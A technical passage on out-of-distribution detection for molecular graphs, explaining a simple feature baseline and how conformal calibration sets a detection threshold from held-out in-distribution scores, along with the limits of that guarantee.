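A baseline that uses only the number of atoms, the number of bonds and the share of each element would show which dataset pairs are easy to tell apart. If it matches a trained detector on a pair, that pair provides little evidence that the detector has learned anything more.

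### Setting a threshold without OOD data

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only in-distribution (ID) graphs. Cai and colleagues describe how it compares a new graph's score with those of held-out ID graphs. In 2025, CGOD applied conformal calibration to whole graphs.

The user first sets aside n ID graphs that played no part in training and computes their scores, $S_1, \dots, S_n$. A new graph x then gets a p-value,

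$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where # counts the held-out graphs that score at least as high as x. The detector flags x if p is no larger than a chosen level α. With 99 held-out graphs and α = 0.05, it flags a new graph if at most four of them score as high.

A new ID graph is flagged with probability at most α. If it comes from the same population as the 99 held-out graphs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. Ties can only lower this chance. This holds for any score and any distribution of graphs, but the p-value can only be as low as 0.05 if there are at least 19 held-out graphs.

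The guarantee is an average over the whole ID population and over possible held-out sets. If 90% of ID molecules belong to common chemical families and 10% to rare ones, the detector could flag 1% of the common molecules and 41% of the rare ones and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. The guarantee also fails if the ID population changes after calibration, for instance when a laboratory starts working on a different series of compounds.

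Conformal calibration doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch OOD graphs, because it uses no information about their scores. At α = 0.05, a detector that assigns random scores would flag about 5% of ID graphs, as guaranteed, but also only about 5% of OOD graphs. A detector that tends to score OOD graphs as more familiar than ID graphs would do even worse. On the HIV size split with MiniMol, softmax confidence calibrated at the same level would still meet the false-alarm guarantee but catch fewer than 2% of the OOD molecules.
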